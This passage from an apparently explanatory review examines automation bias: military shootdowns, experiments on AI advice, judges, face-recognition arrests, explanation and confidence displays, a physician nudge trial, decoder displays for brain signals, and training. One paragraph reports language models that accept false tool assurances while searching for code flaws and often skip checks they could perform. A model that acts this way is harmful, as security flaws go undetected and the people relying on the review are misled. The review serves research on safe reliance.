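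*What is Human in Judgment?* describes the crew as rejecting a correct output, but it seems at least as likely that they failed to take it in. The ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American warship a year earlier. A sailor could misread a display in those conditions without distrusting it.

The evidence that doctrine caused these errors is stronger for Patriot than for Aegis. Army guidance from 2002, the year before the shootdowns, made automatic engagement the default. For Aegis, Kahn and colleagues quote a training manual that instructs sailors to assume a contact is an enemy if time is short and the contact fails to return the right identification signal. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, so it can't show how that crew learned to use the system. The two services also prepared for different threats. Patriot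 crews expected ballistic missiles, which leave very little time for a human decision.

Giving people more control isn't always safer. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle and manual corrections would make a crash more likely.

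### Knowledge of AI and willingness to change an answer

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice on a simplified military task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries judged whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings, wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice that appeared to come from an AI or a human analyst, which they could accept or reject. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right.

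Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to be wary of it, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with a lot to be better judges. They combined familiarity, experience and knowledge into an index from 0 to 1. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top.

This curve describes influence, not automation bias, because it counts corrected mistakes as well as abandoned right answers.

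The top of the curve is also uncertain. Horowitz and Kahn fitted it with a term for the index, x, and another for its square:

log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289x − 1.547x² + effects of other factors

This equation peaks where x is 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. The 16% prediction is for an index of 1, but the highest score in the summary statistics was 0.86, where the equation gives about 19%. Roughly three-quarters of participants scored below 0.32, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the data provide little evidence about experts.

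Participants also had good reason to consider advice. On average, they got 53% of the five practice rounds right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The aircraft's features were visible in the easier rounds, but many people apparently could not use them. Those who got every practice round right switched their answers after 18% of AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who got none right.

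### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* reports the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. It counts switching to a wrong answer on AI advice as automation bias, and failing to follow correct AI advice as algorithm aversion. The table covers only the easier rounds.

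| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Automation bias | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Algorithm aversion | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The first percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds where the advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, the adjusted rates were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for cadets. These rates still include participants who were already wrong and so had no right answer to abandon. If participants were initially right as often in these rounds as during practice, the public abandoned about 35% of its right answers and the cadets about 11%.

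The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge they can't prove it. Skill is another possible explanation. Cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right and the public 52%, so the cadets had better reason to keep their own answers. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are only a rough measure of skill. The public also took part three years earlier, in 2022.

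Algorithm aversion looks far more common than automation bias in both groups, but much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers counted. They define following advice as switching to it, so someone who gave the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as averse. They say they considered only advice that contradicted the first answer, but their totals are close to the number expected if they had included all easier rounds with AI advice (about 1,560 for the public and 524 for cadets). If the advice was right in about half of the public's 1,592 rounds, the 718 cases of "aversion" would make up 90% of the rounds with right advice, which is implausible unless they include people who already agreed with the AI.

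People also tend to keep their first answers. A participant who never switched would make no automation bias errors in this experiment but would miss every useful correction. If 52% of the public's first answers were right and those cases are excluded, the public rejected about 304 of roughly 382 real corrections, or 80%. By the same calculation, cadets rejected about half. These rough figures suggest that cadets may have used good advice better than the public did, a difference not visible in the published rates.

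Neither group resisted AI advice more than human advice, so the label "algorithm aversion" doesn't fit well. Cadets switched in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice, and the public in 12.1% and 11.1%. (The paper's summary tables give switching rates about twice as high, so only the comparison between advisers is useful.)

The experiment could not detect omission errors because participants never had to decide what it meant when an AI gave no warning. They either received a recommendation or learned that their team could not reach them, in which case their first answer stood. To measure omission errors, researchers would need a system that normally flags hostile aircraft but sometimes fails to flag one.

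### A simulated nuclear warning

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis that tested reliance on AI in a more extreme situation. The 113 participants imagined five crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they had 105 seconds to read 25 warning indicators, estimate the risk of a North Korean attack and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that appeared to come from an AI using the same indicators.

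After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had attacked. In the fifth, the indicators did not suggest a high risk, but the AI put the probability of attack at 67% and recommended a strike.

| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had made an obvious error earlier | 9.1% |

These percentages match 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the effect depends on a few decisions. The result is still striking because the AI had no information that participants lacked. Participants might reasonably have thought it could interpret 25 indicators better than they could in under two minutes, but four crises were very little evidence on which to launch a nuclear strike.

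No group received the same assessment from a human expert, so the experiment doesn't show whether people were deferring to AI in particular or to any adviser who seemed competent. Most participants reported no relevant expertise, and their survey answers had none of the consequences of a real launch. Tao notes that real officers might be more careful, but might also have come to trust a system after years of using it. The low rate after an earlier error suggests that showing people failures could be useful training.

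### Benefit officials and judges

Officials sometimes believe a computer over a large body of contrary evidence, as happened in the UK Post Office prosecutions. Experiments in public administration suggest that they may also follow advice selectively. In 2022 Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments from the Netherlands on "selective adherence", in which people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

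Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's first experiment, with 605 people, found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. The second, with 904, found the same. It also found selective adherence, with no significant difference between the algorithm and the expert. The third tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, but they had no comparable group of officials from before it.

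The researchers treated automation bias as following an algorithm's advice more than an equally qualified human's. Finding no difference therefore doesn't mean that participants weighed the contrary evidence properly, because they could have given too much weight to both advisers.

Research on judges also provides little evidence that people simply obey a score. From 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider a risk assessment in bail decisions. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that judges released more defendants at first but gradually returned to their earlier habits. Alex Albright, an economist, found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation of leniency for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. This resembles selective adherence, although court records can't show what the judges were thinking. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin,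 Kosuke Imai and colleagues randomly provided or withheld risk scores and found that the scores had little effect on bail decisions.

A judge may also have good reasons to depart from a score. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in Virginia sentencing and found that judges often treated young defendants more leniently than their scores implied. Youth raises the predicted risk of reoffending, but a judge may consider a young person less blameworthy. As with rejected job applicants, nobody learns which jailed defendants' scores were wrong.

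### Wrongful arrests after face recognition

Face recognition software gives police possible suspects by comparing a photograph with a database and ranking the most similar faces. It can return a convincing candidate even when the culprit isn't in the database.

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search had matched a blurry security-camera image to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Police had then shown a set of photographs to a security contractor, who picked Williams although she had seen only the recording, not the theft itself. He spent about 30 hours in custody, and prosecutors dropped the case.

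The contractor's choice largely repeated the software's search, so it was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the recording, and someone comparing faces with that recording would be likely to choose him for the same reason. The nurse who counts a decoder's prior twice makes a similar mistake. Location data, fingerprints or an alibi would be a better check because they don't depend on what the suspect looks like.

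Police sometimes make an arrest despite contrary evidence. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search matched him and the victim picked him from a set of photographs, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter and 70 pounds lighter. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. If the officers knew the description but gave more weight to the match and the victim's identification, this was the strong form of automation bias, though they may have relied mainly on the identification.

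In January 2025 the Washington Post reported at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. It also found that 15 police departments had arrested suspects without independent evidence connecting them to the crime. These cases show that officers have treated a match as an identification when it is only a lead. Nobody knows how often this happens, because the eight cases are only those that became public and the number of searches that led to arrests is unknown.

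### Language models that defer to tools

Language models can also rely too readily on automated advice. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) asked models to find security flaws in code with notes from static analysis, which examines a program without running it. Some notes falsely claimed that a necessary safety check was present (false assurances) or missing (false alarms). Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances cut one model's detection of real flaws from 75% to 64%, and the largest fall among the eleven model configurations was 19 percentage points. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy, apparently because they made the models look for the check and find it. The model that fell to 64% disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When asked to verify each claim separately, it refuted about three-quarters of both kinds, so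 it could usually detect a false assurance but often didn't check. Showing it the refuted claims before it judged new code raised its accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, but another model's gain was smaller and could have been due to chance. The researchers wrote the false notes and showed the models each function in isolation, so the study doesn't measure how often real analysis tools mislead models.

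## Explanations and displayed confidence as safeguards

Many people in the studies above accepted wrong advice even though they had the evidence to reject it. Designers often try to prevent this by showing why a system gave an answer or how confident it is. Most of the evidence on these displays concerns AI advice. The case for using them with decoded brain signals rests mainly on how decoders work rather than on experiments with the people who read the output.

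### What an explanation gives the user

An explanation of a single output can take several forms:

- Highlighted regions, or heatmaps, mark the parts of an image or text that most affected the output.
- Feature weights are numbers for how much each piece of information, such as a patient's age, pushed the system toward or away from its answer.
- Examples are past cases that influenced the system or resemble the current one.
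- Written reasons argue for the answer in ordinary language.

Explanations and displayed confidence can tell a user something about the system without showing whether its answer is right. A heatmap on a chest X-ray may indicate that the system responded to a shadow, but the doctor still has to work out whether the shadow is a tumour. Explanations may even misrepresent the system itself. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) points out that common explanation methods only approximate a complex model, so their explanations can be incomplete or misleading. A language model's written reasons can also sound plausible without reflecting how it reached its answer.

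An explanation can help users judge whether an AI's answer is right only if it tends to be less convincing when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a user finds its explanation convincing in 90% of the right cases and 80% of the wrong ones. The user would be convinced by 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones. A convincing explanation therefore raises the chance that the answer is right only from 80% to about 82%, and a user who accepts every convincing answer accepts 16 of the AI's 20 errors.

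### Experiments in which explanations raised acceptance

When an AI is much more accurate than the people using it, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, even if they can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this gap in accuracy in early studies that seemed to show explanations helped, where people made better decisions with an AI that explained itself than they did alone. In one study, people spotting fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

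Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 online participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and on 65% of the 20 logic questions. Every group with AI help saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted text or, for the logic questions, a short written argument.

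For the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time when they worked alone and 89% of the time when they saw the AI's answer and confidence. When they also saw highlights supporting the AI's answer, they were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, adding explanations brought no significant improvement over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong. On the book reviews, the explanation instead raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on those reviews and learned to rely on it less. Participants found out after each answer whether they had been right, which few doctors or judges do.

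Explanations can mislead partly because they usually present only the case for the AI's answer. A book review might begin with praise and end with a complaint. If the AI highlights the praise, a hurried reader may stop there and accept that the review is positive. Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the best evidence for each answer. In a pilot study with beer reviews, this reduced the harm from wrong advice but also reduced the benefit from correct advice.

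They then tested an adaptive version that showed both sides only when the AI's confidence was below about 89%. This threshold split each set of reviews in half. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews above it and 18 of the 25 below it, so its confidence helped identify doubtful answers. The adaptive explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was uncertain, but did not significantly improve their final accuracy. People who doubted the AI still had to find the right answer themselves.

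Participants liked the better explanations but didn't perform better with them. For the beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw the adaptive version with evidence selected by a researcher said the AI's help was useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. For the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A hospital that chose an explanation tool by asking staff which one they found helpful could therefore pick one that doesn't improve their accuracy.

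### Later evidence on trust and responsibility

Later research with professionals found similar problems. Romeo and Conti describe a 2023 study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues in which radiologists read mammograms with or without heatmaps. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the heatmaps tended to increase overdiagnosis, probably because radiologists focused on the highlighted areas and neglected the rest of the image. Overall, the groups did not differ significantly.

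Making explanations more or less detailed doesn't reliably reduce automation bias. Among the 35 studies in Romeo and Conti's review, one found that complex explanations increased mental effort and made advice harder to evaluate, while another found that very simple explanations made people most vulnerable to wrong recommendations. A third offered several types of explanation and found no significant improvement in people's ability to detect errors. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations can make a system more acceptable but are often not enough to reduce automation bias, and they recommend designs that prompt users to verify outputs. Their review is an incomplete count of successes and failures because it excluded conference papers, including Bansal's experiment and much other computer science research.

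Matschak and colleagues offer a reason the results are so mixed. They asked 200 people to classify prices with an AI's help, gave some of them explanations based on feature weights, and counted how often people abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Explanations directly reduced these switches. But they also increased people's trust in the AI's competence and made them assign more responsibility to it, and both changes were associated with more switches to wrong answers. The researchers found no comparable effects on switches from wrong answers to right ones.

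If this account is correct, an explanation may help users who study it find the flaw, but it may also lead users who merely notice it to relax, so whether it helps depends on which effect is larger. The evidence for the indirect effects is weaker than the evidence for the effects of the explanations themselves, because the experiment varied the explanations but did not separately vary trust or responsibility. People who trust an AI more may also differ in other ways that make them follow it.

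### When an explanation makes checking easier

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task alone. They varied both kinds of effort in experiments where participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested the right exit 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route crossed a wall.

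In the first experiment, with 340 participants, the drawn route made no reliable difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares. In mazes of 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Solving a large maze alone takes a long time, but checking whether a drawn route crosses a wall is fairly quick.

The form of the explanation mattered too. A second experiment replaced the drawn route with written directions such as "left, up, right", which participants had to trace through the maze themselves. These participants accepted wrong suggestions more often than people who saw the drawn route, and about as often as people who saw no explanation. In a third, exploratory experiment, the drawn route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 participants who saw this version accepted no wrong suggestions.

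The cost model described earlier gives the same result. If solving a hard case alone takes 10 units of effort and prevents an expected loss of only 4, an explanation that reduces the effort of checking to 2 makes checking worthwhile, but an explanation that also takes 10 to check does not.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce over-reliance, but errors are unusually easy to spot in mazes. A route to the wrong exit has to cross a wall, so a complete explanation of a wrong answer always contains a visible error. In medicine, an explanation of a wrong diagnosis may contain only true statements. For example, an AI that mistakes a blood clot in the lung for pneumonia might correctly cite the patient's fever and cough, which either condition can cause. To discover the error, the doctor has to look for evidence the explanation left out.

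*Measuring the Effect of Mental Workload and Explanations on Appropriate AI Reliance* (Zhang, Ketenci Argin and colleagues, 2024) studied difficulty of this second kind. The 34 participants identified objects in distorted photographs, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 80% of the time. The researchers used EEG to estimate how much mental effort each photograph required. Participants relied on the advice appropriately for photographs that took little effort, but over-relied on it for those that took a lot. Heatmaps made no significant difference in either case, though a study this small could miss a modest benefit.

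A large maze has a definite answer that takes time to find, and a drawn route saves that time. A distorted photograph is hard because it may fit several answers, and a heatmap that points to a blurred patch doesn't make the patch clearer. Many medical decisions are hard for the same reason as the photograph. An explanation is more likely to help with them if it gives the doctor something definite to check, such as the laboratory result that the advice depends on.

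### Calibration

Displaying the system's confidence takes less of the user's time than an explanation, but it helps only if the stated confidence matches the system's accuracy. If a tool displays 90% confidence on each of 200 cases and is right on 150 of them, its accuracy is 75%, so it is overconfident by 15 percentage points. A doctor who trusts the 90% figure will expect 20 errors rather than the actual 50.

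To measure calibration across all of a tool's outputs, researchers group cases with similar confidence into bins and compute the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N is the total number of cases, and Σ means adding up the results for all the bins. The vertical bars mean that overconfidence and underconfidence both count as errors. If the 200 cases are the tool's only outputs, its expected calibration error is 0.15. Suppose it also states 60% confidence on another 300 cases and is right on 180 of them, which is exactly 60%. The error is then:

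(200/500) × |0.75 − 0.90| + (300/500) × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

The overall figure has fallen to 6 points, but the tool is as overconfident as before on the answers users are most likely to accept without checking. A buyer should therefore ask for the results for each bin as well as the average.

Each bin also needs enough cases. A perfectly calibrated tool that assigns 90% confidence to only ten cases will get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time by chance. With 200 cases, a gap of 15 points would almost never occur by chance.

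Engineers can often improve calibration without changing any of the tool's answers. They compare its stated confidence with its accuracy on cases outside its training data, then adjust the displayed figures. In the example, they would replace 90% with 75%. Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their review classifier's confidence scores, which were poorly calibrated.

Even a perfectly calibrated tool can mislead a doctor about an unusual patient. Suppose a tool displays 90% confidence for 200 patients and is right about 180 of them.

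| Patients | Number | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 180 | 171 | 95% |
| Unusual | 20 | 9 | 45% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 90% |

The tool displays 90% confidence, which matches its average accuracy, but for an unusual patient its answer is more likely to be wrong than right. If a clinic uses it on equal numbers of typical and unusual patients, its accuracy falls to 70% while the screen still displays 90%. A doctor who recognises that a patient is unusual has information that the displayed figure does not include.

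### How users can misread a probability

A calibrated confidence figure is an average over all the cases in which the tool displays it. Doctors most need the figure when they disagree with the tool, but in those cases the tool is right less often than the figure indicates. Suppose a doctor and a tool answer yes-or-no questions, the tool is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. In 1,000 cases, they disagree 260 times. The tool is right in 180 of those disagreements (69%) and the doctor in 80.

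This doctor should still usually defer. A doctor who is right 95% of the time should not, because the tool would be right in only 32% of their disagreements. The same displayed "90%" therefore supports opposite decisions for the two doctors. It would be more useful to display how often the tool was right when it disagreed with similar doctors in the past, although someone would first have to establish who was right in those cases.

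The way a designer calculates the confidence figure can also mislead users. For the logic questions, which had four possible answers, Bansal and colleagues rescaled the AI's confidence so that its top two answers added up to 100%. If an AI gave its first choice 40%, its second 25%, and the other two a combined 35%, it would display 62% for its first choice. A user might conclude that the answer was probably right, even though the AI's original confidence implied a 60% chance that it was wrong.

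Users may also understand the figure but not act on it, as in the studies cited earlier where a system's stated uncertainty did not reduce reliance. Showing people when to check the output might work better than showing a number alone.

### A trial of confidence signals for doctors

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of such a display. The same group had earlier found that wrong advice misled doctors who had taken a course on AI.

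The 72 doctors in the new trial had also studied AI. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, they needed at least ten hours of training in using a language model, including how to write prompts and evaluate the output. As in the earlier trial, they had about 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult the AI's recommendations. ChatGPT-5.1 had generated the recommendations in advance, and the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six for both groups.

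The control group saw the recommendations as plain text. The other group saw the same recommendations with two additions, which the researchers call a nudge, a change to the display that encourages a choice without forcing it. The top of the panel showed ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, to remind doctors that it makes mistakes. Below it, each recommendation had a numerical confidence rating and a coloured signal. The researchers prompted three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) to rate their confidence in each recommendation, and based the rating and signal on the average.

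| Signal | Average confidence of the three models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Below ChatGPT's average accuracy | Prompt close scrutiny |
| Orange | At or above that accuracy, but below 100% | Discourage complacency |
| Green | 100% | Indicate full agreement, with standard warnings |

Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the registration, doctors earned one point for each plausible diagnosis, up to three, and one for each correct finding for or against a diagnosis. The final diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and nine if it was reasonable. Up to three suggested next steps earned up to one point each.

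*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports in its abstract that the group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, P = 0.016). If getting one final diagnosis fully right instead of wrong added 10 percentage points to a doctor's average over six cases, a gain of 7.6 points would be equivalent to about three more correct diagnoses for every four doctors.

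This is good evidence that a confidence display can improve doctors' decisions when half of the advice is wrong. It is weaker evidence that the nudge reduced automation bias, because better reasoning on cases with correct advice also raises the score. If the 7.6 points is an average over all six cases and the whole gain came from the three with errors, the gain on those three was about 15 points. But the gain on those cases could also have been larger, and partly offset by doctors rejecting some correct advice because of the nudge.

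The trial tested both parts of the nudge together, so it can't separate the effect of showing doctors ChatGPT's average accuracy from the effect of the coloured signals. The signals also gave doctors new information, since three models had assessed each recommendation, so the improvement may have come from this second opinion rather than from doctors becoming more careful. For a hospital deciding whether to use the display, this distinction matters less than whether the second opinion would be as good in practice.

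There is reason to expect it would be worse. The researchers inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, and GPT-5.1 may detect errors added by someone else more easily than errors it would make itself. The other two models may also make some of the same mistakes, because language models are trained on much of the same text. If all three give high confidence to the same wrong answer, the display will be orange or green.

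Errors are also likely to be rarer in practice than in the trial, which would make a red signal less informative. Suppose the display is red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 20% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 80% of red signals mark a real error, but that falls to 17% if only 5% of recommendations are wrong. Doctors who found five out of six red signals to be false alarms might start ignoring them, and the trial may have been too short to show this because it lasted only six cases.

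Showing a red signal whenever confidence falls below ChatGPT's average accuracy makes false alarms more likely. If that accuracy is 80%, a recommendation with an average confidence of 75% gets a red signal, even though it has a 75% chance of being right if the confidence is calibrated. A doctor who takes red to mean "probably wrong" would rely on the recommendation too little. A hospital could choose a different threshold by weighing the harm from an unchecked error against the time and resources a check takes.

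### What a decoder's display could show

A reader of decoded speech often has no independent evidence with which to check it, so the display has to supply more than a doctor's would. A single confidence figure is not enough, because speech BCIs are often poorly calibrated and even a calibrated figure combines the brain signal with the prior. For the earlier example, in which the system printed "I want to sleep", a more useful display would separate the two sources:

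| | "I want to stop" | "I want to sleep" |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal alone | 75% | 25% |
| Language model alone | 10% | 90% |
| Combined | 25% | 75% |

A nurse who saw this table would know that the printed sentence depended on the language model and that the patient's brain activity favored the other sentence. If the patient had just been asked about stopping a procedure, the nurse might consider both sentences equally likely before considering the brain signal. The signal would then make "stop" 75% likely. The table would also help the nurse avoid counting the prior twice.

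The display could summarise the prior's contribution in one figure with logarithms, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. The prior favoured "sleep" by 9 to 1 and the signal favoured "stop" by 3 to 1. The logarithm of 9 is twice the logarithm of 3, so the prior counted twice as much as the signal. A simpler warning would appear whenever the system would have printed the same sentence with noise in place of the brain signal.

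The sources are easiest to separate when engineers build the decoder and the language model as distinct parts. If the decoder has learned regularities of language in training, its "brain signal" row will contain part of the prior. The engineers would have to measure how much, for example by feeding the decoder noise and recording which sentences it favours.

Readers also need to know how good the recording is. A loose electrode or a tired user can weaken the signal, so that the language model supplies more of the sentence. The display could report the system's accuracy that day on sentences with known answers, and print "no reliable reading" when the signal is too weak. This message may frustrate a family, but it is less dangerous than a fluent sentence that the patient did not intend.

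Alternative readings are useful when they differ in meaning. Showing both "stop" and "sleep" would prompt someone to ask which is correct, but showing "I want to stop" and "I'd like to stop" would not warn anyone of a possible error. For reconstructed pictures, the display could show several images generated from the same recording. If every image contains an aeroplane but the colours and backgrounds differ, the recording probably did not determine those details. The aeroplane could still come from the prior if the system often generates aeroplanes from noise.

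Showing alternatives also carries a risk, because a relative who sees two sentences may choose the one they hoped for, replacing the language model's prior with their own. The patient should make the choice wherever possible, preferably with a blink or another signal that doesn't pass through the decoder.

Bansal's experiments are a reason for caution about all of these designs, because showing people both sides of a case did not reliably make them more accurate. Researchers could test a decoder's display by recording a patient who copies known sentences, then selecting outputs that include some where the prior caused an error. Nurses would act on these outputs after seeing either the plain sentence or the fuller display. The researchers would need to count correct sentences that nurses rejected as well as wrong ones they accepted, because doubting everything a patient says would also do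 harm.

### The operator's own EEG as a safeguard

Brain recordings could also help detect when a person is about to follow wrong advice. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a drone surveillance task in virtual reality. Operators made decisions in poor light while an AI gave them cues, some of which were wrong. A classifier used EEG recorded before each response to estimate how reliable the operator's decision was. The researchers then calculated what teams of different sizes would have decided under several rules.

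One rule was a simple majority vote. Another gave more weight to decisions with a higher EEG-based confidence score. Under this rule, if five operators make the wrong choice with a weight of 0.4 each and three make the right one with a weight of 0.8 each, the right choice wins by 2.4 to 2.0. A third rule combined the EEG score with the confidence that operators reported themselves. The table gives the accuracy of eight-person teams.

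| Rule | AI cue right | AI cue wrong | All trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 99.0% | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| EEG-based confidence | about 96% | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| EEG-based and reported confidence | 99.6% | 63.2% | 93.3% |

When the AI was wrong, the operators' majority decisions were less accurate than the 50% expected from guessing. Adding more operators didn't help, because the same cue misled them all. Operators' confidence was a poor warning sign, as even those who felt very confident were right only about 58% of the time. Weighting decisions by EEG raised the team's accuracy by almost 26 percentage points, though the best individual operator would still have done better, at 82.6%.

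The published figures imply that when the AI's cue was right, the EEG rule was correct in about 96% of trials, three points below the majority vote. They also imply that about 17% of cues were wrong. If each rule's accuracy with right and wrong cues stayed the same, the majority vote would do better than the EEG rule overall whenever fewer than about 10% of cues were wrong. The combined rule did better than the majority vote with both right and wrong cues, so it is a more promising design than EEG alone.

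Baker and colleagues simulated the team decisions afterwards. No team received an EEG warning during the task, so the experiment does not show how operators would respond to one. They might check the cue again, or defer to the EEG score as readily as they had deferred to the AI. A supervisor who overruled an operator because of a wrong score would make a commission error with a second automated system.

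It is also uncertain what the classifier detects. The researchers argue that it picks up visual information that the brain has registered correctly even when the operator follows the wrong cue. As evidence, they list informative signals mostly from the back of the head, where the brain processes vision. But elsewhere they say the most important signals in the same difficult condition were peaks at frontal electrodes and variability over the motor cortex. Eye movements and muscle tension can affect frontal electrodes, so the classifier may partly detect how an operator looks around or tenses up.

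A classifier that used eye movements could still be useful, but it might fail with a different headset or task. Before anyone relied on it, researchers would need to test it on new operators in live conditions, measure its calibration separately for right and wrong AI cues, and compare it with cheaper signals such as response time and eye tracking. Zhang's experiment suggests a more modest use for EEG, since people over-relied on AI mainly when a decision required a lot of mental effort. A system could respond to signs of high effort by giving the operator more time or asking a colleague to review the case, without needing to determine which answer is right.

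## Training, deciding before seeing the advice, and keeping skills

An organisation can change how people work with a system without changing the system's display. It can train them, make them record an answer before they see the advice, or have a colleague check the result. Researchers have tested these methods with automated aids and AI advice, but none of the tests described here involved decoded brain signals.

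### Three kinds of training

General teaching about AI covers what such systems can do and how they fail. The same course can be used for every system, but there is little evidence that such teaching works. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then ranked the possible diagnoses for a case before and after working through it with a chatbot. Accuracy rose for 65 students, fell for 26 and stayed the same for 94.

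Students whose accuracy changed, for better or worse, rated the AI as more influential than other students did. They apparently noticed that the AI had influenced them but could not tell whether it had helped. Every student heard the lecture, so the results don't show what effect it had. The trial of doctors who had taken a 20-hour AI course has the same limitation. West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but they were also better at the task.

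More specific training teaches people how one system fails. In Skitka's second experiment, teaching students about both commission and omission errors cut commission errors by about a third but did not reduce omission errors. A likely reason is that a wrong directive appears at a definite moment, when a trained student can remember to check it. When the aid misses a problem, nothing appears, so students have to watch the gauges all the time to avoid omission errors.

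The strength of the warning also matters. In *Framing the fallibility of computer-aided detection aids cancer detection* (2023), Kunar and Watson had people search mammograms with a program that marked possible cancers. An initial warning about the program's drawbacks made no difference, but a stronger one reduced over-reliance. Explaining why an aid might err can backfire by making people trust it more, as it did in the experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues described earlier.

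In the third kind of training, people experience the system's failures as they practise. In a 2008 study by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely. Similarly, in the simulated nuclear crises, far fewer participants followed the AI's advice to launch a strike if it had made an obvious error earlier.

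Seeing a system fail doesn't always stop people from over-relying on it. In the primary care study, nurses and doctors learned after every case whether the recommendation had been right, and they still accepted half of the wrong ones. People can know that a system makes mistakes without knowing which outputs are wrong. Practice is more likely to help if it also teaches people how to find the error, and if some of the planted failures are silent.

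Ordinary work is a poor substitute for such practice. Someone using an aid with a 2% error rate has about a 36% chance of meeting no errors in the first 50 cases. Long experience with a reliable system may even make people less watchful. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Mosier's group in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

### Recording an answer first

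Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think before they can accept advice. There are three common versions:

- The user records an answer, sees the advice, and then keeps or changes the answer.
- The system shows the case but makes the user wait before it shows the advice.
- The system shows its advice only if the user asks for it.

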